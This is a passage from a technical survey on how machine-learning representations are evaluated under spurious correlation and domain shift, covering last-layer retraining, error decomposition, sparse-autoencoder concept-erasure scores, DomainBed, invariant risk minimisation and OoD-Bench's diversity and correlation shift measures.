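|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17. For lesions without patches, the average of the two classes rose only from 79% to 82%. Much of the worst group's improvement may therefore come from the classifier labelling more lesions of both classes as malignant, as one would expect after moving from training data with 12% malignant cases to a balanced set.

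The patch also still affects the retrained model, since both classes are easier to classify with a patch than without one. The model may have learned to tell a pasted patch from a real one. Le and colleagues looked at which parts of the image activated individual neurons, and found some that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when both were present. Retraining kept some of these neurons. This is direct evidence that the encoder mixes the two features, but it comes from a few example images and from activation maps that Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

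### Dividing the error into parts

Retraining the readout shows how good it could have been. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, extend this idea into a way of dividing up the whole test error. They study models that learn from several domains, such as images from different hospitals, and have to work on new ones. With the encoder fixed, they measure four error rates:

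- e′₀ is the model's error on the training domains.
- e′₁ is the lowest error on the test domains that any readout could achieve if it learned from those domains.
- e′₂ is the error on the test domains of the best single readout for training and test domains together.
- e′₃ is the model's actual error on the test domains.

The test error is then the sum of e′₀ and the three increases from one rate to the next:

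e′₃ = e′₀ + (e′₁ − e′₀) + (e′₂ − e′₁) + (e′₃ − e′₂).

Galstyan and colleagues call the four parts training set underfitting, test set inseparability, training-test misalignment and classifier non-invariance. Inseparability is large if the encoder has lost information needed for the new domains. Misalignment is large if the information is there but arranged differently, so no single readout works for both old and new domains. Non-invariance is large if a good common readout exists but training didn't find it.

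The linear example shows how this can distinguish models that accuracy can't. The error is the unexplained variance, the training domain has c = 0.8, and the test domain has c′ = 0.

| Part of the error | Encoder mixes the measurements, one readout per subspace | Encoder keeps them separate, readout sees both |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Test set inseparability | 3.7% | 1.0% |
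| Training-test misalignment | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Classifier non-invariance | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Total | 12.4% | 12.4% |

Most of the increase in error comes from the encoder in one model and from the readout in the other. But even the perfect encoder has an inseparability of 1.0%, because the correlation made foot length easier to predict in training and is absent at c′ = 0. A small positive inseparability is therefore not evidence of a poor encoder.

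In the experiments of Galstyan and colleagues, the largest source of error depended on the data. For digits whose colours changed between domains, the error on new domains was usually above 80%, but inseparability was close to zero, so a suitable readout could have classified the digits correctly. For tissue images from five hospitals (Camelyon17), the encoder was the main problem for the better models, though its contribution to the error varied widely between training runs.

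They then froze an encoder pretrained without labels on ordinary photographs and trained only a linear readout on the tissue images. With the best settings, the error at the test hospital was 7.0%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch on the same hospitals. The best common readout they could find for this encoder had an error of 6.2%, so the readout accounted for less than one percentage point of the error. The comparison can't separate the effect of freezing from that of pretraining, since the network trained from scratch had neither. It also covers only two unseen hospitals, and at the other one the improvement was much smaller, from 16.4% to 9.7%.

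### Training the encoder and the readout on different data

The decomposition uses only one encoder, so it can't show how well a better encoder would have done. To find out, the experimenter can use a two-by-two design, training one encoder on correlated data and another on uncorrelated data, then freezing both. The experimenter then trains two new readouts for each encoder, one on correlated data and one on uncorrelated data, and tests all four combinations on the same test set, which has groups of equal size.

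The table gives the variance explained at c′ = 0 in the linear example, and then worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report for Waterbirds.

| Encoder trained on | Readout trained on | Linear example, one readout per subspace | Linear example, readout sees both numbers | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated data | Correlated data | 87.6% | 87.6% | 74.9% |
| Correlated data | Uncorrelated data | 88.2% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
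| Uncorrelated data | Correlated data | 90.9% | 87.6% | not reported |
| Uncorrelated data | Uncorrelated data | 90.9% | 90.9% | 91.9% |

Training both the encoder and the readout on correlated data gives the result of the ordinary test, and training both on uncorrelated data gives the accuracy of the reference model. Training the encoder on correlated data and the readout on uncorrelated data is last-layer retraining, and any remaining gap to the reference model is due to the encoder. Training the encoder on uncorrelated data and the readout on correlated data shows whether the readout would use the misleading factor even if the encoder had no reason to mix it in.

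With one readout per subspace, the encoder accounts for 2.7 of the 3.3 points lost in the linear example. If the readout receives both numbers, the same encoder seems to account for none of the loss, because the readout can undo the mixing. An experimenter who wants to measure disentanglement should therefore keep the subspaces fixed when retraining. Ordinary networks have no subspaces, so for them the design can measure only whether the encoder preserves information.

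For Waterbirds, retraining the readout brings the correlated encoder up to the level of the fully uncorrelated model, so the readout seems to explain the entire loss of accuracy. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, since the 91.9% comes from a separate experiment with newly made images, in which the ordinary result was 73.8%. It would also be useful to test an uncorrelated encoder with a correlated readout. Holstege and colleagues' results on artificial data suggest that this combination could have low accuracy, especially if the background features are on a larger scale than the bird features.

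Two precautions follow from the retraining studies. The readouts should be trained on images that weren't used to train the encoder, because Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they reused those images. Both the correlated and the uncorrelated readout should be retrained, on the same number of images, so that they differ only in the correlation in their training data.

### Removing a spurious correlation from a language model

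Researchers have used a similar test on the internal representations of language models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer list of numbers called latents, only a few of which are nonzero for any given input. It learns to do this by reconstructing the activations from the latents. Ideally, each latent would represent one concept, such as a profession or a gender, but nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the latents against.

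Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced a test called spurious correlation removal. They adapted it from a method in which a person inspects the latents that a classifier relies on and deletes the irrelevant ones. For short biographies labelled by profession and gender, the automated version works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman.
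2. Train another classifier to predict gender, and use it to rank the latents by how much they contribute to that prediction.
3. Set the highest-ranked latents to zero and rebuild the activations.
4. Measure how well the original classifier now predicts profession on a balanced set of biographies.

The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the classifier's accuracy before the deletion, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict profession without the bias. If these were 60%, 74% and 95%, the score would be 0.4.

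In the terms used for faces, the training correlation is 1 and the test correlation is 0. Nothing in the training data shows whether the classifier's task is to predict profession or gender, so low accuracy before gender is deleted can't be blamed on the representation. The test measures whether an experimenter can remove gender without damaging profession, which should be easier if they have separate latents.

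*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included the test in a suite of eight and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders, usually deleting 20 latents. The Matryoshka design, which learns coarse and fine concepts together, scored best on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Most other designs scored lower as the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, perhaps because larger autoencoders split a concept into many pieces. Matryoshka's advantage disappeared on a much smaller language model.

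*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts doubt on these rankings. Chanin, who is also an author of *SAEBench*, tested the scores on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders and added a perfect one made from the true features. With ten latents deleted, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. The rank correlation between the score and true quality was 0.65 with ten deletions but −0.64 with 500, where better autoencoders tended to score worse.

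This may be because the number of deletions is fixed. If a single latent holds the unwanted feature, deleting ten also removes nine others that the classifier may rely on. The score then depends on the experimenter's choice of classifier and number of deletions as well as on the autoencoder, much as accuracy under correlation shift depends on the readout.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders even with ten deletions. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. The most reliable alternative in his audit was sparse probing, which trains a readout on only a few latents and measures its accuracy. With four latents, this accuracy had a rank correlation with true quality of 0.65 to 0.76 for features the autoencoders could be expected to learn. Limiting the readout's inputs helps here too, but the test becomes too easy with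 more latents. With 16, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every trained autoencoder, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

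## How domain adaptation and domain generalisation are evaluated

In the correlation-shift test, the experimenter changes only how often two factors occur together. Researchers in domain adaptation and domain generalisation usually change the whole source of the data, which they call the domain, for example by training on photographs and testing on sketches. In domain adaptation, they train the model for a known target domain, usually with unlabelled images from it. In domain generalisation, they train the model on several source domains and test it on a target domain that they left out of training.

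PACS is a standard dataset for both domain adaptation and domain generalisation. It has 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home is similar, with 15,588 images of 65 classes, also in four styles.

### Two procedures

In an adaptation experiment on PACS, a researcher might train a model on class-labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches. The researcher then scores the model by its accuracy on the sketches, using labels withheld from training.

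Many adaptation methods train the encoder to make the two domains look alike. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) does this with adversarial training like that described earlier, against a second network that tries to identify each image's domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, used a DANN to transfer digit recognition between three collections of digits. In all four transfers they tried, accuracy on the target rose in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. A researcher without target labels could not have seen the peak, so an adaptation score depends partly on how the researcher chose when to stop training.

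For domain generalisation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out a common procedure and released software for it called DomainBed. On PACS it works as follows:

1. Hide one style, such as sketches, and use the other three as source domains.
2. Split each domain into 80% for training or final testing and 20% for choosing settings.
3. Train 20 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, and select one of them by a fixed rule.
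4. Measure its accuracy on the hidden style.
5. Repeat with each of the other styles hidden, and average the four accuracies.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole procedure three times with new random choices. Ordinary training on the pooled source domains, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), reached 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on art paintings, 78.0% on cartoons and 79.1% on sketches. The average of 85.7% measures the training method rather than a single network, because each hidden style requires a new network. The correlation-shift test instead uses one encoder at many values of c′.

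### Choosing a model without seeing the target

Step 3 is harder than it looks. The usual way to choose settings is to compare models on held-out data that resemble the test data, and here there are none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a selection rule. They compare three:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the source domains. This makes sense if the target resembles the sources.
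- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains several models for each choice of settings, each without one of the source domains, and tests them on the missing one. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all the sources. This assumes that the domains are like random draws from a larger population of domains.
- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the target itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit each method to 20 such comparisons and don't regard the result as a valid benchmark score.

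Across DomainBed's seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0% with the first rule, 63.8% with the second and 68.9% with the third.

The first rule favours models that rely on a correlation, as in the foot-length example, so it is risky if that correlation changes. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem in domain generalisation.

### How well ordinary training does

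Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that their version of ERM outperformed the best published results on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). That comparison gives ERM an advantage, because most earlier work on PACS used a smaller network. Their own experiments are better evidence because they compared nine methods under equal conditions, using 45,900 trained networks. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

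Later results are more mixed. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, scored 72.9% on five datasets where ERM scored 69.6%. But SWAD doesn't compare the domains, so its higher score doesn't show that looking for features common to them helps.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They selected models by training-domain validation and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. Their results support a more favourable conclusion, because one of these methods, MOOSA, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten main comparisons with several source domains, by 1 to 8 points. The largest gain was in detecting motor faults, 78.2% against 69.9%.

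MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, so its advantage may come from learning better features in general. Another of Dong and colleagues' conclusions, that no method is best everywhere, has stronger support, because the method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on the motors.

Results on smartphone data also depend heavily on the settings. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), ERM++ beat plain ERM in 53% of runs across all the settings tried, and the average difference was zero. Researchers still compare new methods with ERM on DomainBed's datasets, for example in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Overall, well-tuned ERM remains hard to beat by a large margin, though some methods now beat it.

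### What the network knew beforehand

Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before the experiment began. If the hidden domain is photographs, the network has already seen many images like them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested how much this matters by training either the whole network or only its last layer on the source domains. The table gives their accuracies on PACS and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a neural network's features to measure how much each style differs from ImageNet. The last column comes from *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), which reports results for a linear classifier trained on features from CLIP, a network that learned from images and captions collected from the web.

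| Hidden style | FID from ImageNet | ImageNet network, last layer trained | ImageNet network, all layers trained | CLIP, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Art painting | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% | 95.9% |
| Cartoon | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% | 97.5% |
| Sketch | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% | 87.0% |

Training the layers before the last on paintings, cartoons and sketches did not change accuracy on photographs, so that accuracy comes almost entirely from pretraining on ImageNet. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave a higher average accuracy than training the whole network, 67.9% against 65.5%. When Yu and colleagues started from a network pretrained on unlabelled images, training the whole network did better, with 57.3% against 43.4% for the last layer alone.

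This is good evidence of leakage but not proof, because training all the layers on a small dataset can also damage features that were already good, which would produce the same pattern. Photographs also aren't a new style for a model that was pretrained on them without labels.

CLIP averages 95% accuracy on PACS, nearly ten points above DomainBed's ERM. But its web training images probably include many cartoons and sketches, so it is unclear whether any of the four PACS styles is new to it. To address this, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) proposes harder tests and makes CLIP forget some domains before testing it.

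Yu and colleagues make two recommendations. The first is to start from networks pretrained without labels, or from scratch. When they did this, several methods changed rank, though SWAD came first every time. With one network, Fishr fell from third to eighth of ten, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Some of these changes mean little because the methods scored so similarly. With a different network, the methods ranked second to seventh were all within half a point of one another.

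The second recommendation is to test each trained model on several target domains. A researcher who secretly chooses settings by target accuracy gains less if the same settings must work on several targets. On one group of domains, choosing settings this way raised accuracy by 1.3 points with one target and by 0.7 points with three.

### How the procedures compare

| | Domain adaptation | Domain generalisation | Correlation-shift test |
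|---|---|---|---|
| Number of source domains | Often one | Usually several | One |
| Labels for the second factor | The domain of each image | The domain of each training image | Both factors for each test image, and usually for training images too |
| Access to the target | Unlabelled images | None during training | None during training, but the experimenter chooses c′ |
| What shifts | Anything that differs between the domains | Anything that differs between the domains | The correlation between two chosen factors |
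| What the score is meant to judge | How well a method prepares a model for this target | How well a training method copes with unfamiliar domains | How well a representation separates the two factors |

The fourth row largely determines how a drop in accuracy can be interpreted. When a model does badly on sketches, it may have relied on a misleading correlation, or it may never have learned to recognise an outline without colour or texture. In the correlation-shift test, every combination of factor values appears in both training and test data, so a drop is much less likely to be caused by unfamiliar images.

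The procedures also need different reference points. Dong and colleagues use a model trained directly on the target domain, rather than one trained on uncorrelated data. On a dataset of people, animals and cartoon characters, using video and sound, this model reached 92.8% accuracy, while the best generalisation method reached 71.0%. But a model trained on the target domain can also use correlations that hold only there, so part of that gap may be impossible to close for any method trained without target data.

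### The domain as a second factor

Despite these differences, the mathematics is largely the same. Let Y be the class of an image, D its domain and z the representation from which the classifier predicts Y. In the earlier notation, Y is s₁, D is s₂ and z is the class subspace. An encoder that makes the domains indistinguishable gives z the same distribution in each of them, which is the condition

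I(z; D) = 0.

This is the unconditional MI condition, with the domain label itself as the second subspace. Funke and colleagues note that when the class shares differ between domains, class and domain are correlated. The condition then fails for the same reason as in their Proposition 3.1. Putting the domain label in place of z₂ in the earlier inequality gives

H(Y | z) ≥ I(Y; D) − I(z; D).

Suppose a dataset contains only dogs and horses, and 90% of the photographs but only 10% of the sketches show dogs. With equal numbers of photographs and sketches, class and domain have a correlation of 0.8 and share 0.53 bits of information, like smiling and sex in the 1,000 faces. A representation with the same distribution in both domains must therefore lack at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the class.

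Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound on classification errors. Let ε_S and ε_T be the error rates on the source and the target. Let d_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class shares of the two domains, and d_Z the same distance between the distributions of their representations. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

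ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

The proof uses the fact that if the representations are similar in both domains, the same classifier must predict a similar share of dogs in each. If the true shares are far apart, the classifier must mislabel many images in at least one domain.

For the dogs and horses, the divergence between the class shares is 0.53, so d_Y is 0.73. If the encoder aligns the domains perfectly, d_Z is zero and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.27. If d_Z is 0.4, the bound falls to 0.05. With equal numbers of images per domain, the divergence between the class shares equals the mutual information between class and domain, I(Y; D), so the bound for perfect alignment is half of I(Y; D).

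The actual errors are much worse than the bound in this case. With perfect alignment, a classifier that makes no mistakes on the photographs labels 90% of them as dogs, so it must also label 90% of the sketches as dogs. Only 10% of the sketches are dogs, so it gets at least 80% of them wrong. More generally, the error rates on the two domains must add up to at least the difference between the domains' class shares.

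| Share of dogs in photographs and sketches | Zhao and colleagues' bound on the sum of the error rates | Smallest possible sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.27 | 0.8 |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always tight. But *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) emphasises that it applies to any method that aligns the domains, so a better training algorithm can't avoid it. The bound may also explain why the digit classifiers' accuracy fell after its early peak, since the three collections contain different shares of each digit.

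### Aligning the domains within each class

Equal class shares don't guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues give an example where the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A classifier that predicts class 1 only for inputs between −½ and 1½ is always right in both domains.

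If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 and match perfectly, but class 1 is in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any prediction at a given encoded value is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 1. The bound does not capture this failure because the class shares are the same in both domains. *DIRL* (2020), a study of transfer from simulation to real robots, calls it cross-label matching and distinguishes it from the mixing of classes that happens when their shares differ.

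Both problems disappear if the encoder matches the domains separately within each class, so that photographed dogs have the same distribution as sketched dogs, and likewise for horses. In symbols, this is

I(z; D | Y) = 0,

which is the CMI condition with the domain as the second factor. In the dogs and horses example, a representation equal to the class label meets it, even though z and D share 0.53 bits. In the example with the two ranges, I(z; D) is zero but I(z; D | Y) is one bit, because anyone who knows the class can tell the domain from z.

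As with the smile subspace earlier, accuracy within each class is then the same in both domains, but overall accuracy can still differ. If a classifier recognises 95% of the dogs and 85% of the horses, it is right on 94% of the photographs and 86% of the sketches. This difference comes only from the class shares, so a drop in accuracy between domains does not always indicate a leak.

In domain adaptation, the target has no class labels, so a method has to estimate the target's class shares or guess the labels. Wrong guesses can lead it to match dogs in one domain with horses in the other. Domain generalisation avoids this problem because all the source domains are labelled. Yet in DomainBed, a version of DANN that matches domains within each class averaged 66.1% accuracy, slightly below both ordinary DANN (66.4%) and ERM (67.0%). Matching within each class doesn't help much if class and domain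 are nearly independent to begin with, or if adversarial training doesn't achieve the match.

The same idea has worked better with spurious attributes in place of domains. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) measured the average distance between the representations of images that have the same class but different attributes, such as the same digit in two colours. They found that networks with larger distances had lower worst-group accuracy. They also proved that, apart from sampling error, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss within a class is at most a constant times this distance. Training to reduce the distance gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier method that also used no attribute labels in training.

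Their distance is stricter than the CMI condition. It is zero only if every image of a class has the same representation, whereas the CMI condition allows representations within a class to vary as long as they vary in the same way for each attribute value.

### Using several domains to find which correlations hold

The CMI penalty requires someone to decide beforehand which correlation the model shouldn't use. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to identify that correlation from the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The association between cows and green is strong in both, but its strength varies, which suggests that it may not hold elsewhere. ERM loses this information because it pools the pictures.

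IRM looks for a representation Φ such that the same classifier w is the best possible one in every training domain. With Rᵉ for the error in domain e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every domain e.

This is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They let Φ be the whole predictor, multiply its output by a number w, and check whether changing w from 1 would reduce the error in any domain. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

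Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the foot-length example, suppose there are two training populations, with correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 between foot length and height. The best weights on the foot and height measurements are 0.87 and 0.07 in the first population and 0.81 and 0.14 in the second. The weight on height doubles, so no single predictor that uses both measurements is best in both populations. If the representation contains only the foot measurement, the best weight is 0.91 in each. IRM can therefore find the separated predictor without labels for height, as long as the training data record which population each person came from.

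However, the signal is weak. ERM on the pooled populations gives the weights 0.85 and 0.10. The best multiplier for this predictor's output is 1.008 in the first population and 0.993 in the second. Both are so close to 1 that λ must be above about 34 for the separated predictor to have a lower IRMv1 objective than this one.

A stable readout also doesn't guarantee a separated representation. The predictor 0.50x₁ + 0.45x₂ mixes the two measurements almost equally, yet its best multiplier is exactly 1 at every correlation, so its penalty is zero. It explains 86% of the variance in foot length at a correlation of 0.8, 50% at zero and 14% at −0.8. IRM rejects it here only because its training error is higher than the separated predictor's. Adding populations with other positive correlations would leave the penalty at zero.

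Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training domains can extend to all domains in certain linear problems. For d inputs and a representation of rank r (in effect, r separate numbers), this takes more than d − r + d/r training domains that differ in sufficiently varied ways. With ten inputs and a rank of five, that means at least eight domains. They do not prove a similar result for non-linear networks.

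### IRM on coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green to match its label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The correlation between colour and label is therefore 0.6 and 0.8 in the training domains and −0.8 in the test domain, which makes this a correlation-shift test.

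ERM had an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73% of a network given only grey digits. IRM can distinguish colour from shape because colour predicts the label more reliably in one training domain than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both.

In DomainBed, IRM's advantage on these digits depended entirely on how the model was chosen. The accuracies below are averaged over hiding each domain in turn, so they can't be compared with those above.

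| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Training-domain validation gives higher scores to models that use colour, so it tends to rule out the settings with which IRM ignores colour. Cross-validation holds out one of the dataset's three domains for testing and another for validation. This leaves only one for training, but IRM needs at least two because it works by comparing them.

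Other work has found cases where IRM fails. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tests IRM on a version of the coloured digits with two colours per label, mixed 60:40 in one domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM does no better than ERM, although a network given only grey digits works perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs simple problems with two yes-or-no features in which the practical version of IRM finds a worse predictor than both ERM and the original form of IRM.

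### Three kinds of invariance

If the domains' best predictions for a given representation are all the same, the domain gives no further information about the class once z is known. IRM therefore aims at I(Y; D | z) = 0, though in practice it compares only average predictions. The chain rule connects this with the two other conditions:

I(Y; D) + I(z; D | Y) = I(z; D) + I(Y; D | z).

| What stays the same across domains | Condition | When it conflicts with accurate prediction |
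|---|---|---|
| The distribution of the representation | I(z; D) = 0 | The class shares differ |
| The distribution within each class | I(z; D \| Y) = 0 | The classes themselves vary in relevant ways |
| The best prediction from the representation | I(Y; D \| z) = 0 | The images are unclear and the class shares differ |

When each class has the same share in every domain, I(Y; D) is zero, so matching the domains within each class also satisfies both of the other conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore expect that within-class matching can do as well as IRM on Coloured MNIST. They point out that it would fail if the mix of digits within a class changed between domains, for example if one domain had more fives and another more nines.

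The second and third conditions can conflict when the class shares differ between domains. An unclear outline is more likely to be a dog in the photographs, where 90% of the animals are dogs, than in the sketches. A representation can meet the second condition by treating the outline the same way in both domains, but the best guess about the animal will still depend on the domain.

Funke and colleagues suggest combining IRM, or a similar method, with the CMI penalty. The first would use several domains to find which correlations change, and the penalty would then remove the model's reliance on them. The penalty needs labels for the factor involved, so someone would still have to identify the unstable cue, such as background colour.

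## Which standard benchmarks contain a correlation shift

A classifier that does well on the held-out sketches in PACS may still rely on misleading correlations. The sketches can reveal this only if some cue that predicts the class in the other three styles predicts it differently in sketches. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Correct-N-Contrast, argue that benchmarks such as Office and VLCS (photographs of five object classes from four collections) have no such cue, because the features specific to each domain aren't correlated with the classes. A model may do worse in a new domain because the style is unfamiliar, even if it never used style to tell the classes apart.

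### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned this distinction into two measurable quantities. They separate the features that determine an image's class from all its other features, such as the background. Let z be the other features, with density p(z) in the training data and q(z) in the test data. The set S contains the values of z that occur in only one of the two datasets, and T contains the values that occur in both. Then

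diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz,

where y runs over the classes. Pencil lines on white paper add to the diversity shift if they occur only in the test images. A green background that goes with cows in training and with camels in the test adds to the correlation shift. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. Both formulas assume that each class has the same share of the training and test data, which reweighting can arrange.

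In the face example, y is smiling and z is the person's sex. If both factors are evenly split, half the people in each dataset are men, so the diversity shift is zero. The share of men who smile is (1 + c)/2 in training and (1 + c′)/2 in the test, a difference of |c − c′|/2. The share who don't smile differs by the same amount, so the sum over y is |c − c′|. The calculation for women gives the same result, and therefore

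correlation shift = ½ (½ |c − c′| + ½ |c − c′|) = |c − c′|/2.

Changing the correlation from 0.8 to 0 is a correlation shift of 0.4, and changing it from 0.8 to −0.8 is a shift of 0.8. The test that Funke and colleagues propose is therefore a pure correlation shift, and the experimenter chooses its size.

The diversity shift and the correlation shift add up to at most 1, so they can't both be large. The diversity shift is the average share of the training and test data whose features lie in S, and the correlation shift can't exceed the average share whose features lie in T. Suppose the training images are photographs in which cows stand on grass, and the test images are sketches in which camels stand on grass. A model that relied on grass would fail, but the correlation shift would be zero, because z includes the style as well as the grass and no value of z occurs in both datasets. When the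 diversity shift is large, a correlation shift of zero is therefore weak evidence that the correlations stayed the same.

### Measuring the shifts without knowing the features

For most datasets, nobody has a list of the features that don't determine the class, so Ye, Li and colleagues train a network to tell whether an image comes from the training or the test data. The network reduces each image to eight numbers, and its last part takes those numbers and the image's class label as input. With the faces, the eight numbers would need to record only the person's sex, because a man labelled "smiling" is more likely to come from the data with the higher correlation.

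They then estimate two densities over these eight numbers, one for the training images and one for the test images. Regions where either density is almost zero count as S, and the rest count as T. They approximate the integrals using 10,000 sampled points.

The last column below gives the results of the two-valued formula for the group sizes in their versions of CelebA and NICO, and for the original colour shares of Coloured MNIST, with the training domains pooled.

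| Dataset | Estimated diversity shift | Estimated correlation shift | Correlation shift by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | unknown |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | unknown |
| Terra Incognita (wild animals, by camera location) | 0.92 | 0.00 | unknown |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images, by hospital) | 1.07 | 0.00 | unknown |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| CelebA (blond hair, with sex as the misleading factor) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
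| NICO (animals and vehicles, by setting) | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The estimates separate the datasets into two clear groups, but they're poor measures of the size of the shift. NICO has the largest correlation shift of the three by construction, but the smallest estimate. In its training images, 96% of the animals are in a forest or on grass, and in its test images 90% are on snow or a beach, while the vehicles follow the opposite pattern. The network used to detect the change has only 400 test images to learn from, and if it doesn't learn to recognise the settings, the estimate will be too low.

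On coloured digits, where the cue is obvious, the estimates are closer. For shifts that should be 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, Ye, Li and colleagues obtained 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. (They call their settings correlations, but the results fit far better if the settings are the shares of digits whose colour matches the label.)

The diversity estimates are unstable too. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above 1, the maximum the definition allows, and its standard error is 0.80. With other network designs, single runs on PACS gave diversity shifts from 0.5 to 2.7. So the table shows which kind of shift a network detects more easily, but it doesn't prove that the first four datasets have no correlation shift.

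Ye, Li and colleagues also estimated a correlation shift of 0.49 between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that people can hardly distinguish from the original. This shift might explain why networks do worse on ImageNet-V2. But ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, so some of the estimated shift may be noise.

### How the methods ranked on each side

Ye, Li and colleagues compared ERM with 15 specialised methods on these seven datasets. A method gains one point for each dataset on which it beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and loses one for each on which it trails ERM by more than that. The table shows seven of the 16 methods, with their accuracies on the datasets that have a correlation shift. RSC hides the features a classifier relies on most, MMD makes representations similar across domains, and VREx penalises differences in error between the training domains.

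| Method | Points, diversity shift | Points, correlation shift | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
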